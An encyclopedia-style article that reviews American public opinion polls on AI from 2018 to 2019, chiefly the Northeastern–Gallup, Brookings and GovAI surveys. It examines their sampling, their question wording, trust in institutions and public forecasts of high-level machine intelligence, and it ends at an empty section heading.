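# Public opinion polls on AI risk and governance, 2018 to 2019

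## The Northeastern–Gallup and Brookings surveys of American opinion

Public opinion polls on artificial intelligence (AI) ask people what they expect from the technology, what worries them about it, and what governments and companies should do. The oldest questions concern work. Between 1983 and 2003, the US National Science Foundation ran eight surveys asking whether computers and factory automation would create more jobs than they eliminated. The European Union covered robots and AI in Eurobarometer's *Attitudes towards the impact of digitisation and automation on daily life* (2017), which followed surveys in 2012 and 2014. In April 2017, Morning Consult asked 2,200 Americans 39 questions about AI. According to Scherer's *Poll Shows Strong Support for AI Regulation Though Respondents Admit Limited Knowledge* (2017), 71% supported national regulation and half agreed that AI was humanity's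 greatest existential threat, although 48% had heard little or nothing about AI.

Pollsters had asked whether to regulate AI before 2018, and that year they also asked who should be in charge. The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, asked who should decide how AI systems are designed. In the GovAI survey, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe of the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford asked which institutions people trusted to build and manage the technology.

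How well a poll's answers apply to a whole country depends on how the pollster found the respondents. In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of selection, so the pollster can calculate a margin of error, the range within which sampling chance alone is likely to move a percentage. For a simple random sample of *n* people, the margin at the usual 95% confidence level is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the share giving an answer. When *p* is one half, the margin is 1.7 percentage points for 3,300 people and 4.6 for 460. An opt-in online panel is a pool of volunteers from which the pollster picks a sample resembling the population. It is cheaper, but the formula does not account for differences between volunteers and everyone else.

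Pollsters weight answers, counting some more than others so that the sample resembles the population. In one Brookings poll, people aged 18 to 24 made up 6.9% of the sample but 13.9% of American internet users, so weighting by age alone would count each of their answers about twice. Pollsters also choose whether to offer a "don't know" answer, and that choice can change a result by far more than the margin of error.

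### The Northeastern–Gallup survey

Northeastern University and Gallup published *Optimism and Anxiety* in 2018. The report is based on a mail survey of 3,297 American adults, who answered 58 questions between 15 September and 10 October 2017. Gallup drew households from the US Postal Service's list of addresses, picked the member of each household with the next birthday, and sent the questions in English and Spanish, followed by postcard reminders. Gallup put the margin of error for this probability sample at 2 points after allowing for weighting. Estimates for subgroups are much less precise, with a margin of 6 points for the 461 respondents aged 18 to 35. Gallup published no response rate, so readers cannot tell how many people did not respond or whether they thought differently about AI.

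The questionnaire defined AI broadly, as computers, robots or other technology able to do what humans do, and also to learn and carry out tasks that may be beyond humans. Navigation programs and streaming services counted, and most respondents already used some product of that sort. That helps to explain why 79% called AI's effect on their own lives so far mostly or very positive, since some of that approval presumably reflects satisfaction with products such as navigation programs.

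In the survey, 76% of adults agreed that AI would fundamentally change how people work and live over the next ten years. The best-known figure is that 77% of this group expected the effect to be positive. About 59% of all adults (0.76 × 0.77) therefore both expected a fundamental change and welcomed it. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, nevertheless quoted the result as 77% of Americans. The mistake is understandable, because Northeastern and Gallup state the base correctly in their summary but omit it in their pages on age groups, where 79% appears to be the share of *all* 18- to 35-year-olds who are optimistic.

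The slip may matter less than the arithmetic suggests. The published table does not show what the remaining 24% thought, so the share of all adults who were optimistic could be anywhere from 59%, if none of that 24% were, to 83%, if all of them were. On a neighbouring question, whose base was all adults, 74% expected AI to affect their own lives positively in ten years' time. A large majority of the public was therefore probably optimistic, but the survey does not establish that it was 77%. The question printed in the same table offers "neither positive nor negative" as an answer, yet fewer than half a percent of respondents appear in the third column, labelled "No impact". Either almost nobody wanted the middle option or the form respondents filled in did not offer it as printed.

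Respondents were optimistic about life in general but pessimistic about the economy. Sixty-three percent expected AI to widen the gap between rich and poor, including 71% of liberals and 60% of conservatives. Fifty-eight percent called AI the greater threat to American jobs, while 42% chose immigration and offshoring. But only 23% of employed adults were very or somewhat worried about losing their own job to new technology (28% of those without a bachelor's degree and 15% of those with one). In their introduction, Northeastern and Gallup restate this as "most Americans (77%)" not thinking their job is at risk, though this 77% covers only people in work, unlike the survey's other 77%. They also note that Americans are commonly more optimistic about their own lives than about the country. The same split appeared in Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in which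 Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs but workers did not expect to lose theirs.

Seventy percent agreed that the federal government should do more to regulate companies that use AI, including 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans. The statement they agreed with said the regulation would protect consumers' personal information, privacy and security, which few people would object to. Fewer respondents supported public money for AI research, with 36% wanting more federal funding for university research and 26% wanting tax breaks for companies doing such research.

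In a second round, between April and June 2019, Gallup polled 4,394 Americans, 3,049 Canadians and 3,208 British adults, online this time but again from a probability sample. In Northeastern University and Gallup's *Facing the Future* (2019), the share of American workers worried about their own jobs had fallen to 17%, compared with 34% in Britain and 37% in Canada. The two organisations could not explain the difference, since workers in the three countries were about equally likely to say that their employer had already cut jobs because of technology. Northeastern University's *New Northeastern-Gallup poll* (2019) puts the share expecting a positive effect on work and life at 67% in the United States, 70% in Britain and 72% in Canada. The American figure cannot be compared directly with the earlier 77%, because the university does not say which respondents it is based on and the survey had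 moved from paper to the web.

### The Brookings polls

Darrell West, a vice president at Brookings, ran four polls in the summer of 2018, each with ten questions. He used Google Surveys, a platform that showed short questionnaires to people using the web. He surveyed adult internet users and weighted their answers by gender, age and region to match Census Bureau estimates for that group. Unlike Gallup, he did not weight by education, though answers to several questions in the Northeastern–Gallup survey differed by education. He published no margin of error, and his published list of questions included no definition of AI. Google donated the use of the platform, and Brookings states that the questions and findings were the researchers' own.

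West defends the platform by citing a Pew Research Center comparison of Google's results with Pew's own telephone polls on 43 questions. The median difference was about three points, which is respectable, but half of the differences were at least that large.

The first poll surveyed 1,535 people from 9 to 11 May and appeared in the Brookings Institution's *Brookings survey finds worries over AI impact on jobs and personal privacy*. Forty-nine percent thought AI would reduce personal privacy, and 5% thought it would increase it. Forty-two percent said government officials should regulate AI, and 17% said they should not. Thirty-two percent called AI a threat to human beings, and 24% said it was not. Many respondents had no answer, including 34% on privacy, 41% on regulation, 44% on whether AI is a threat, and 53% on whether it would make daily life easier or harder.

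Those gaps also make it harder to compare men and women. Men were more likely than women to say that AI would reduce jobs, erode privacy and threaten humanity, but also more likely to say it would make their lives easier. A single attitude doesn't easily explain all four differences. A simpler explanation is that more women chose "don't know", which lowers their share of both positive and negative answers to any question.

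West asked respondents which country led in AI and which would lead in ten years. Twenty-one percent named the United States in both cases, while China rose from 15% to 20% and Japan fell from 19% to 14%. Respondents therefore expected China to rise, mostly at Japan's expense. West's headline also mentioned concern that the United States would fall behind China, but he did not ask whether China's rise bothered them.

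In June West turned to robots, with 2,021 respondents. The Brookings Institution's *Brookings survey finds 52 percent believe robots will perform most human activities* takes its title from a question about the next 30 years, on which 23% thought such an advance not very likely and 25% gave no answer. Asked whether the government should set up a Federal Robotics Commission to regulate the development and use of robots, 32% said yes, 29% said no and 39% did not know. (The article also says that 29% were worried about robots. Its own table adds up to 17%.)

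The July poll, of 2,066 people, was about self-driving cars. According to the Brookings Institution's *Brookings survey finds only 21 percent willing to ride*, 54% wanted the government to regulate these cars very much and another 26% somewhat. Within ten weeks, the same pollster, using the same platform, had found 42% support for regulating AI, 32% for a robotics commission and 80% for regulating self-driving cars. Part of the spread comes from the answer choices, since the mildest option about cars was "not very much" and nobody could pick "not at all". Part probably reflects a real difference in opinion, because deaths involving self-driving cars had recently been in the news, whereas a robotics commission would have been a new agency for a problem few people had encountered. Among those who gave an answer, 71% favoured regulating AI and only 52% favoured the commission. Support for "AI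 regulation" in general is therefore a poor guide to support for any particular body.

The last poll, of 2,000 people on 19 to 21 August, bears most directly on governance. The Brookings Institution's *Brookings survey finds divided views on artificial intelligence for warfare* reports that 30% said AI technologies should be developed for warfare and 39% said they should not. West then asked the same people to suppose that adversaries were known to be developing them already. Support rose to 45% and opposition fell to 25%. The share without an answer fell only from 32% to 30%, so the added condition seems mainly to have shifted people who already had a view.

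Sixty-two percent thought it important that human values guide AI and 21% thought it unimportant, though West did not specify whose values. Between 54% and 67% backed each of six duties for companies, including an ethics code, a review board and a record of coding decisions. When West asked who should decide how AI systems are designed and deployed, half of the sample gave no answer. Nineteen percent chose the general public, 11% company leaders, 9% legislators, 7% software coders and 4% judges. The list did not include regulators or scientists, which may have left some people without a choice they liked. No more than 26% gave no answer on the company duties, so many people who had a view on those duties gave none on who should decide.

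### Does AI destroy more jobs than it creates?

The Gallup and Brookings surveys asked almost the same question about AI and jobs, and their results show how much the way a pollster asks can affect the answers. Gallup asked whether more use of AI would eliminate more jobs than it created. 73% said yes, 14% expected more jobs and 13% expected no effect. Seven months later, Brookings found that only 38% thought AI would reduce jobs, while 12% thought it would create them and 13% expected no effect.

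The other 37% of the Brookings sample did not know or gave no answer. Gallup's published results have no such category and add up to 100. A fairer comparison takes only the people who named a direction:

- Northeastern–Gallup: 73 / (73 + 14) = 84% expected a net loss.
- Brookings: 38 / (38 + 12) = 76% expected a net loss.

Dropping both the non-answers and the people who expected no effect reduces the gap from 35 points to 8. Dropping only the non-answers raises the Brookings figure to 60% and leaves a gap of 13 points. Both calculations assume that the undecided would have split like everyone else if pressed, which nobody can check. The remaining gap could come from the different populations, the wording, or the fact that Gallup told people what AI was.

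Correcting for "don't know" answers does not always reconcile two polls. In West's July poll, 21% said they were likely to ride in a self-driving car and 61% said they were unlikely to. He compared this with a Pew poll of May 2017, in which 44% said they would ride in one and 56% said they would not, and pointed out that Pew had removed the "don't know" answers. Removing them from West's poll gives 26% and 74%, which closes only 5 points of the 23-point gap in willingness to ride. Something else must explain the rest, and the fatal accidents are an obvious candidate.

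In the June 2018 GovAI survey, Zhang and Dafoe reused an old National Science Foundation question about jobs, asking people how much they agreed that "automation and AI will create more jobs than they will eliminate". When the statement gave no date, 27% agreed, 49% disagreed and 24% did not know.

| Survey | More jobs lost | More jobs created | No effect | Don't know or no answer | Net loss, among those naming a direction |
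|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northeastern–Gallup, 2017 | 73% | 14% | 13% | none published | 84% |
| Brookings, May 2018 | 38% | 12% | 13% | 37% | 76% |
| GovAI, June 2018 | 49% | 27% | not offered | 24% | 65% |
| Northeastern–Gallup, 2019 (US) | 71% | 16% | 14% | none published | 82% |

Pessimists outnumber optimists in every row. The GovAI figure is the least pessimistic, perhaps because its statement was optimistic and some people tend to agree with any statement they are given.

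On the repeated item, agreement that the machines would create more jobs had fallen by 12 points since 2003, and "don't know" answers had risen by 18 points. Disagreement was close to its historical level. Zhang and Dafoe offer three possible explanations and do not choose between them. They had replaced "computers and factory automation" with "automation and AI", which covers more of the economy and may leave people less sure. They also surveyed people online, while the older surveys were by telephone, and studies disagree on whether online surveys draw more "don't know" answers. The third explanation is that opinion had really changed.

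Zhang and Dafoe also ran a survey experiment, randomly assigning respondents to see the statement with no date or with a horizon of 10, 20 or 50 years. In the 10-, 20- and 50-year groups, 21%, 22% and 22% agreed, while 53%, 52% and 54% disagreed. The differences between the horizons were not statistically significant. Zhang and Dafoe call this puzzling, since anyone who expects machines to take over more work over time should be more pessimistic about 50 years than about 10. They suggest that people may expect a decade of disruption, after which institutions adapt and the labour market stabilises.

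The survey's design may also explain the result. Each group had only about 500 people, too few to detect a true difference in agreement of much less than 5 points. Each person also saw only one version of the question, so nobody had to compare the near future with the distant one. Someone who thinks automation destroys jobs may give that answer whatever date the question mentions.

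## The GovAI survey on governance priorities and trust in institutions

The jobs question was a small part of the GovAI survey. Zhang and Dafoe also asked 2,000 Americans which problems with AI most needed attention, and which institutions they trusted to build and manage it. The Center for the Governance of AI ran the survey with money from the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund and Good Ventures. Zhang and Dafoe expected the public to gain influence over AI policy, as it had over immigration and climate policy, and wanted to know what people thought before that happened. They also hoped to learn where the public needed educating, so they were not disinterested. But they published the full questionnaire and the data, and called their findings "more suggestive than conclusive".

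YouGov, a polling company, interviewed 2,387 members of its opt-in online panel between 6 and 14 June 2018. It then selected 2,000 of them to match a sample from a large Census Bureau survey on gender, age, race and education, according to the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix A*. It weighted their answers, partly by how people had voted in 2016. Zhang and Dafoe pre-registered their analysis by filing a public plan before analysing the data, which makes it harder to run many tests and report only the striking results.

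Zhang and Dafoe showed each person five randomly chosen items from each of several long lists, so that a short questionnaire could cover many topics (the median respondent took 13 minutes). A typical item therefore has 600 to 800 ratings and a margin of error of 3.5 to 4 points, compared with about 2 if everyone had rated it. When they calculated averages, they replaced each "don't know" with the overall average answer, which slightly narrows the differences between items.

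### Support for AI and for managing it carefully

Before asking whether people supported developing AI, Zhang and Dafoe defined it as computer systems that perform tasks or make decisions usually requiring human intelligence. They also showed each respondent five examples of what AI already did, from a list of 14. The full list, printed with the questionnaire in the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix B*, includes translation, spam filtering and skin cancer diagnosis, but no weapons. Of the respondents, 41% supported developing AI, 22% opposed it, 28% were neutral and 10% did not know. People who have just read such examples are probably more likely to support AI than people who have not.

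Support for developing AI was much higher among college graduates (57%) than among people with a high school education or less (29%), and among households earning over $100,000 (59%) than among those earning under $30,000 (33%). It was also higher among men (47%) than women (35%). Zhang and Dafoe suggest that groups whose jobs are easier to automate are less enthusiastic, but they did not test this.

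Support was 58% among people with computing experience and 31% among those without it, a gap about as large as the one for education. Computing experience was also the strongest predictor of support in a regression, which estimates the effect of each characteristic while holding the others constant. But Zhang and Dafoe defined experience broadly. About a quarter of respondents had taken at least one college course in computer science and only 11% said they could program, yet 37% of the sample counted as experienced, which is nearly everyone who selected any item on the list. The result may reflect the kind of person who takes such a course as much as knowledge of AI.

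Americans were far less divided on whether AI needs careful management. Zhang and Dafoe borrowed a statement from the 2017 Eurobarometer that robots and AI are technologies that "require careful management", and 82% of Americans agreed, compared with 88% of people in the European Union. The gap is almost entirely due to the 12% of Americans who did not know, against 5% of Europeans. Among people who gave an opinion, 93% agreed in both places. Zhang and Dafoe also randomly varied whether the statement mentioned AI, robots or both, which made no significant difference. Such broad agreement is weak evidence of which policies people support, because a person who wants a new regulator and a person who wants companies to test their products properly can both agree with the statement.

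### Thirteen governance challenges

The survey asked about 13 specific governance challenges. Each respondent read short descriptions of five of them and estimated how likely each was to affect large numbers of people within ten years, first in the United States and then around the world. Respondents also rated how important it was for technology companies and governments to manage each challenge carefully, from 0 (not at all important) to 3 (very important).

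Zhang and Dafoe's four highest-ranked governance challenges were surveillance that violates privacy and civil liberties, fake and harmful content online, cyber attacks, and data privacy. Respondents gave each a 66% to 69% chance of affecting many Americans, and the news media had covered all four heavily. The ranking multiplies likelihood by importance, and it depends mostly on likelihood. On importance alone, fake content falls to joint eighth and a ban on autonomous weapons rises to third. Average importance ranged only from 2.47 to 2.62, and the published frequencies imply a margin of error of about 0.05 or 0.06 for each average, so most of the challenges are statistically indistinguishable from their neighbours in the importance ranking.

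Surprisingly, respondents rated "critical AI systems failures" the least important challenge, at 2.47, even though the survey described these as accidents in military systems or infrastructure that some worry could kill 10% or more of all humans. "Value alignment" scored 2.55, though its description mentioned only that AI might act against its users' values, for example by physically harming people. Zhang and Dafoe argue that respondents discounted importance by probability, and so rated a terrible but unlikely event below a milder, more likely one.

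The likelihood ratings do not fit this explanation well. Respondents gave critical failures a 55% chance of affecting large numbers of Americans and value alignment a 60% chance. If importance were simply probability multiplied by severity, that difference could reverse the ranking only if people thought the mass deaths were less than 10% worse than the harms from misaligned AI. Respondents thought bias in criminal justice was about as likely as critical failures, both in the United States and abroad, and they also rated it more important, at 2.53. Autonomous weapons had the same 55% likelihood in the United States and an importance score of 2.58, although people thought them more likely to affect the rest of the world (62%, against 58% for critical failures). Across all 13 challenges, the correlation between likelihood in the United States and importance is only about 0.4.

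A weaker version of the argument still holds. Respondents estimated the chance that critical failures would affect "large numbers of people", which a long power cut would do. They may have expected power cuts and thought the death of a tenth of humanity very unlikely, but the survey had no question that distinguished the two. The 55% also shouldn't be taken literally, because Zhang and Dafoe warn that on a similar question about global risks, people may have chosen answers near the middle of the scale.

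The format of the question offers a simpler explanation. More than half of respondents chose "very important" for every one of the 13 challenges, which left little room for a catastrophe to score higher. The value alignment item also opened with the aim of making AI "safe, trustworthy, and aligned with human values", which is hard to call unimportant, while the critical failures item mentioned deaths only at the very end. The 0.08-point gap between the two items is about as large as the margin of error for such a difference. The data show that the mention of mass death did not make people care noticeably more about critical failures, but they do not firmly show that people cared less.

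Importance ratings varied more by age than by challenge. About 85% of people aged 73 and over rated the challenges very important, compared with 40% of those under 38. Only 176 respondents were in the oldest group, or roughly 68 for each challenge, but a 45-point gap is far too large to be due to chance. Zhang and Dafoe think the gap may explain why older people were less keen on developing AI. But it appears on nearly every item, so older respondents may simply have been more willing to call any problem very important.

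### A US–China arms race

One of the challenges in the survey was preventing an AI arms race between the United States and China. Zhang and Dafoe ran a survey experiment to test whether arguments about such a race would change people's minds. All respondents read that analysts believed a race was beginning. A control group of 510 read nothing else, while three other groups of about 500 each also read one message: that the United States must stay ahead of China, that a race risked catastrophic war (with a warning from Elon Musk), or that a race endangered all of humanity (with a warning from Stephen Hawking). Respondents then said whether the United States should invest more in military AI and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China.

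Only the message about the risk of war had a significant effect, and only on support for military investment. Agreement fell from 49% in the control group to 46%, and disagreement rose from 14% to 20%. Zhang and Dafoe describe this as a 27% decrease, which appears to be the relative fall in the average score, from about 0.6 to 0.4 on a scale from −2 to 2, rather than a 27-point drop in support.

Even the modest effect is doubtful. The Musk and Hawking messages shared the same paragraph on the dangers of a race and differed only in the quotations that followed, yet agreement in the Hawking group was 50%. Hawking's quotation ended more hopefully, saying that well-managed AI could do good, which may explain the difference. But three messages and two questions made six tests, and if these were independent, at least one would appear significant by chance about a quarter of the time.

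Respondents also saw little conflict between the two policies. About half of the control group supported each policy, and the correlation between the answers across the whole sample was close to zero (−0.05).

### Whom people trusted with AI

To measure trust, Zhang and Dafoe asked people how much confidence they had in institutions "to develop AI in the best interests of the public", and how much confidence they had in institutions to manage AI's development and use in the public's interest. Respondents could answer a great deal of confidence (3), a fair amount (2), not too much (1), none (0) or "don't know".

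Zhang and Dafoe write that each question covered 15 institutions, but the questionnaire lists 15 for trust to develop AI and only 13 for trust to manage it. Those 13 received exactly 10,000 ratings in total, or five from each of 2,000 people. Each institution therefore had about 667 raters on the first question and 769 on the second. Only seven were on both lists: technology companies in general, Google, Facebook, Apple, Microsoft, Amazon, and intergovernmental research organisations such as CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. In their conference paper on the survey, *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Zhang and Dafoe say that one of the questions seemed inappropriate for some institutions.

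The table gives the share of respondents with a great deal or a fair amount of confidence in the main institutions.

| Institution | Trust to develop AI | Trust to manage AI | Don't know (develop / manage) |
|---|---|---|---|
| University researchers | 50% | not asked | 15% |
| US military | 49% | not asked | 12% |
| Technology companies | 44% | 42% | 12% / 13% |
| Microsoft | 44% | 38% | 11% / 15% |
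| Intergovernmental research organisations (e.g. CERN) | 41% | 37% | 19% / 18% |
| Non-profit AI research organisation (e.g. OpenAI) | 40% | not asked | 23% |
| Google | 39% | 33% | 13% / 14% |
| Partnership on AI | not asked | 39% | 19% |
| Scientific organisations (e.g. AAAI) | not asked | 38% | 21% |
| US civilian government | 30% | not asked | 14% |
| United Nations | not asked | 29% | 13% |
| US federal government | not asked | 27% | 13% |
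| Facebook | 19% | 21% | 13% / 13% |

(Zhang and Dafoe print 41% for technology companies and 26% for the federal government on trust to manage, a point below what their own tables add up to.)

With 667 raters, the margin of error is just under 4 points for a single institution and roughly 5 points for the gap between two. Universities and the military are statistically tied. Universities' lead over technology companies barely exceeds the margin, and the military's lead over them falls within it. The military's lead over the civilian government, technology companies' lead over the federal government, and Facebook's last place on both questions all clearly exceed the margin. Zhang and Dafoe also report that people trusted each big company less than "tech companies" as a category. On trust to manage AI, that difference exceeds the margin for Google, Apple, Amazon and Facebook, but Microsoft's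 is within the margin on both questions.

Respondents were not asked whether the military should manage AI, so its high score of 49% is not evidence that Americans wanted it to regulate AI. The finding that respondents trusted technology companies more than the federal government is sounder, because both figures come from the same question. That finding seems at odds with the Northeastern–Gallup survey, in which a majority favored more federal regulation. People may want the government to restrain companies without having much confidence in either, and in the Brookings poll half of respondents could not say who should decide how AI is designed.

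### Views of AI or views of institutions?

Most respondents had probably never considered whether the military or Microsoft would be better at developing AI, so they may have answered from their general opinion of each institution. Zhang and Dafoe point to a 2016 Pew survey in which large majorities trusted the military and scientists to act in the public interest, while 73% had little or no confidence in elected officials. The answers about AI follow the same order.

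Facebook's score also seems to reflect people's opinion of the company as a whole. Its chief executive had testified to Congress in April 2018, two months before the survey, about the leak of users' data to the consultancy Cambridge Analytica. The scandal cannot fully explain the score, because Zhang and Dafoe had already found unusually low confidence in Facebook in a pilot survey in July 2017.

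For six of the seven institutions on both lists, trust to manage the use of AI was 2 to 6 points lower than trust to develop it. For Facebook, it was slightly higher. These differences are small, given that a person could trust Google's engineers to write good software without wanting Google to police it. Respondents may have judged each institution by its general reputation. In a later review, *Public Opinion Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang (2021) treats it as an open question whether a company's reputation affects how people see its AI products.

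The 2020 paper appears to include a more direct test. Zhang and Dafoe report that trust in institutions did not predict support for developing AI, unlike in research on genetically modified food and nanotechnology. This analysis was not in their pre-registered plan, and the published results are difficult to interpret because the tables give a coefficient for each type of institution relative to a reference type, but none for how much trust a respondent expressed. If that is the whole model, it compares respondents who were randomly assigned different institutions to rate, and would show no relationship even if trust strongly predicted support.

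Trust scores for unfamiliar organisations are hard to interpret because respondents may have been judging the descriptions they were given. The questionnaire described the Partnership on AI, which discusses the technology's effects, as "an association of tech companies, academics, and civil society groups". Eighty-one percent of people rated it, many of them presumably on the basis of that description. For other obscure bodies, respondents could hover over the name to read a description, and some of these were flattering. The one for AAAI, an association of AI scientists, mentioned "responsible use of AI", and the one for OpenAI said that it sought to develop safe AI. These scores show that people like the idea of independent experts, but they don't measure trust in the organisations themselves. OpenAI's score became outdated especially quickly, because the company announced in March 2019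 that it would stop being purely a non-profit.

"Don't know" answers also affect the ranking. Technology companies appear to be the most trusted to manage AI, at 42%, compared with 39% for the Partnership on AI and 38% for scientific organisations. Among people who gave an opinion, the figure is 48% for all three.

### Trust among AI researchers, and since 2018

For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues asked similar questions in September and October 2019 of people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. Of the 3,030 researchers contacted, 524 responded. On the same scale of 0 to 3, respondents working in the United States rated their trust in the US military at 0.73, compared with 1.56 among the public. Researchers trusted the United Nations much more than the public did, at 1.74 compared with 1.06. Both groups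 trusted Facebook least of the American technology companies.

Zhang and colleagues asked researchers to suppose that each organisation could strongly shape advanced AI, whereas the public had rated the military only on developing AI and the United Nations only on managing it. The researchers also worked in many countries, which may explain part of their trust in the United Nations. The response rate was 17%, so researchers who cared about governance may be overrepresented. Still, the different wording is unlikely to account for a gap of 0.8 points on the military.

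Researchers and the public agreed on many of the governance challenges, including data privacy, surveillance and the safety of self-driving cars. But researchers ranked preventing critical failures among their top five, while the public had ranked it last. Researchers were also much less concerned about competition with China, rating it 1.8 compared with the public's 2.5.

More recent surveys do not show that trust has recovered. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) reviewed surveys mainly from the United States and Britain. They found broad support for regulating AI, low to moderate trust in technology companies to govern themselves, and often limited trust in governments. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 27% of Americans trusted businesses a lot or some to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 but still above the levels of 2023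 and 2024. The 27% is not directly comparable with the 42% who trusted technology companies to manage AI in 2018, because Gallup asked about businesses of every kind and used a different scale.

The change is easier to see among young adults, who were the age group least concerned about AI's problems in the GovAI survey. Between 2025 and 2026, trust in businesses' use of AI fell from 30% to 20% among Americans aged 18 to 29, and 47% of them now think AI does more harm than good, compared with 39% of all adults.

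## The GovAI survey on high-level machine intelligence

After asking about the AI of 2018, Zhang and Dafoe ended the GovAI survey with questions about high-level machine intelligence, which did not yet exist. They defined it for respondents as machines that could do "almost all tasks" of value to today's economy, each better than the median human. These tasks included asking subtle common-sense questions, as a travel agent does, but excluded those that law or culture reserves for people, such as serving on a jury. All 2,000 respondents then estimated when such machines would exist, said whether they supported developing them, and judged how the machines would affect humanity.

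Zhang and Dafoe had already helped to put similar questions to AI researchers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2018) surveyed people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 of the 1,634 contacted replied in May and June 2016. The survey defined high-level machine intelligence as unaided machines that "can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This test is much stricter because it covers every task rather than almost all, requires the machine to be cheaper, and compares it with the people who do the job rather than the median human. The median human cannot set a broken bone or audit a company, so a machine could beat the median human at both and still be worse than any professional.

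### Forecasts by the public and by researchers

In the Center for the Governance of AI's *High-level machine intelligence*, Zhang and Dafoe report that the median respondent gave a 54% chance of such machines by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068. To compare the public with the researchers, they fitted a smooth curve through each person's three estimates and averaged the curves. The public's average curve reached 50% in 2026, while the researchers' reached it in 2061. (The 2026 date adds little to the forecast for 2028. The average answer for 2028 was 54%, so the curve had to cross 50% shortly before.)

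Zhang and Dafoe doubted that the different definitions explained the 35-year gap, because they thought it too large and because they had run a pilot survey in July 2017 that they say used the researchers' definition. Neither reason is convincing. The pilot, on the online labour marketplace Mechanical Turk, produced similar medians of 44% for 2027, 62% for 2037 and 83% for 2067. But the definition they print for it is not the researchers' definition. It describes computers with "the intelligence of an average human being" and doesn't mention cost or the ability to do every task. Wording can also move these forecasts by far more than 35 years. When Grace and colleagues asked some researchers about the full automation of all occupations, which they considered a logically similar question, the even-odds date was 122 years away instead of 45.

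An older survey of experts, by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, allows a fairer comparison. Its definition required machines to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, which is close to the definition the public read. Its experts expected the chance of this to reach 50% between 2040 and 2050, still 14 to 24 years later than the public did. The question format probably made the gap look smaller, too. The public was asked only for the chance of success by fixed years, and researchers gave later dates in that format than when they named the year by which the chance would reach a fixed level.

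The researchers also disagreed widely among themselves. Those with a first degree from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, while those with one from North America expected it in 74 years.

The 195 GovAI respondents with a degree in computing or engineering gave, on average, a 48% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2028 and 69% by 2068, compared with 55% and 81% among everyone else. They still expected it decades earlier than the researchers did. Most respondents probably had little to base a forecast on. Zhang and Dafoe also asked 493 respondents which of ten technologies used AI. All ten did, but only 36% picked Google Search and 29% Google Translate.

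### The median respondent who made no forecast

The 54% figure for 2028 comes from how Zhang and Dafoe treated missing answers. According to the questionnaire in the Center for the Governance of AI's appendix, respondents chose among seven ranges, which Zhang and Dafoe coded as 2.5%, 12.5%, 30%, 50%, 70%, 87.5% and 97.5%. No respondent therefore answered 54%. As the center's methodology explains, they counted each "don't know" or skipped question as the average answer. For 2028 that average was 54%, and they assigned it to 257 people.

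The median forecast of a 54% chance is the value substituted for respondents who gave no forecast. Of the 2,000 respondents, 948 chose 50% or less, 795 chose 70% or more, and 257 gave no forecast. When all the responses are ranked from lowest to highest, with the substituted values included, the 1,000th and 1,001st both fall among those 257. Weighting does not change this, because 48% of the weighted sample falls below the substituted value and 39% above it.

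Without the substituted answers, 1,743 respondents remain, and their median answer is the 40–60% range, labelled "equally likely as unlikely". The table shows the effect at each horizon.

| Forecast for | Published median | Median of those who gave a forecast | Average | No forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 54% | 50% | 54% | 13% |
| 2038 | 70% | 70% | 70% | 14% |
| 2068 | 88% | 88% | 80% | 16% |

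The published median for 2038, 70.4%, is also a substituted value, but it is close to a real answer. The 88% for 2068 is a real answer, rounded up from 87.5%.

The error is small, and the headline would be correct if it described 54% as Americans' average estimate. But the published median suggests that the public leans slightly towards "yes", when the median respondent chose the option for even odds, which people also tend to choose when they have no idea. Some answers look careless as well. Only 29 people called high-level machine intelligence very unlikely to exist in 20 years, but 46 called it very unlikely to exist in 50, even though the longer period leaves more time to develop it.

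### The forecast at the end of 2026

High-level machine intelligence, as Zhang and Dafoe defined it, has not arrived, and the year by which the public gave it even odds of arriving is almost over. AI models do meet parts of the definition. They can ask customers the questions a travel agent would, and they write, translate and program better than the median human, although the median human cannot program. The best models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

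Machines have not yet met the "almost all tasks" part of the definition. It includes manual work, and machines are nowhere near beating the median human at most of what cleaners, nurses and builders do. They are closer in office work, because the comparison is with the median human rather than the median accountant, though their ability to handle long projects with no clear measure of success is still in doubt. This does not refute the public's 54% forecast, which runs until June 2028. Even if the definition is not met by then, an event given roughly even odds should fail to happen about half the time.

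Some of the researchers' forecasts have proved wrong. Their median estimate was that AI would take about 34 years, until around 2050, to match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics competition for undergraduates, but AI has already passed that level.

Current experts still expect a long wait for something comparable. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a panel questioned in April and May. To count as artificial general intelligence, a system had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050. Superforecasters, people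 with a strong record of accurate predictions, expected it in 2047.

Both dates assume that it happens this century. Multiplying 80% by one half gives only about a 40% chance by 2050, so without that assumption the experts' even-odds date is later, probably in the second half of the 2050s. This test is harder than the public's because it requires a top professional's performance, but easier because it excludes manual work, so it cannot show who was right in 2018. The panel has also underestimated the pace of AI progress before. Its median expert expected the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% reliability to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but one model had already reached 3.1 hours by 8 May, before the survey closed.

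Other forecasters expect a much earlier date. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that respondents to a 2025 forecasting survey gave a median of 2030 for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. These volunteers are presumably more interested in AI than most people, and the project calls their timelines fairly aggressive.

### Support and expected impact

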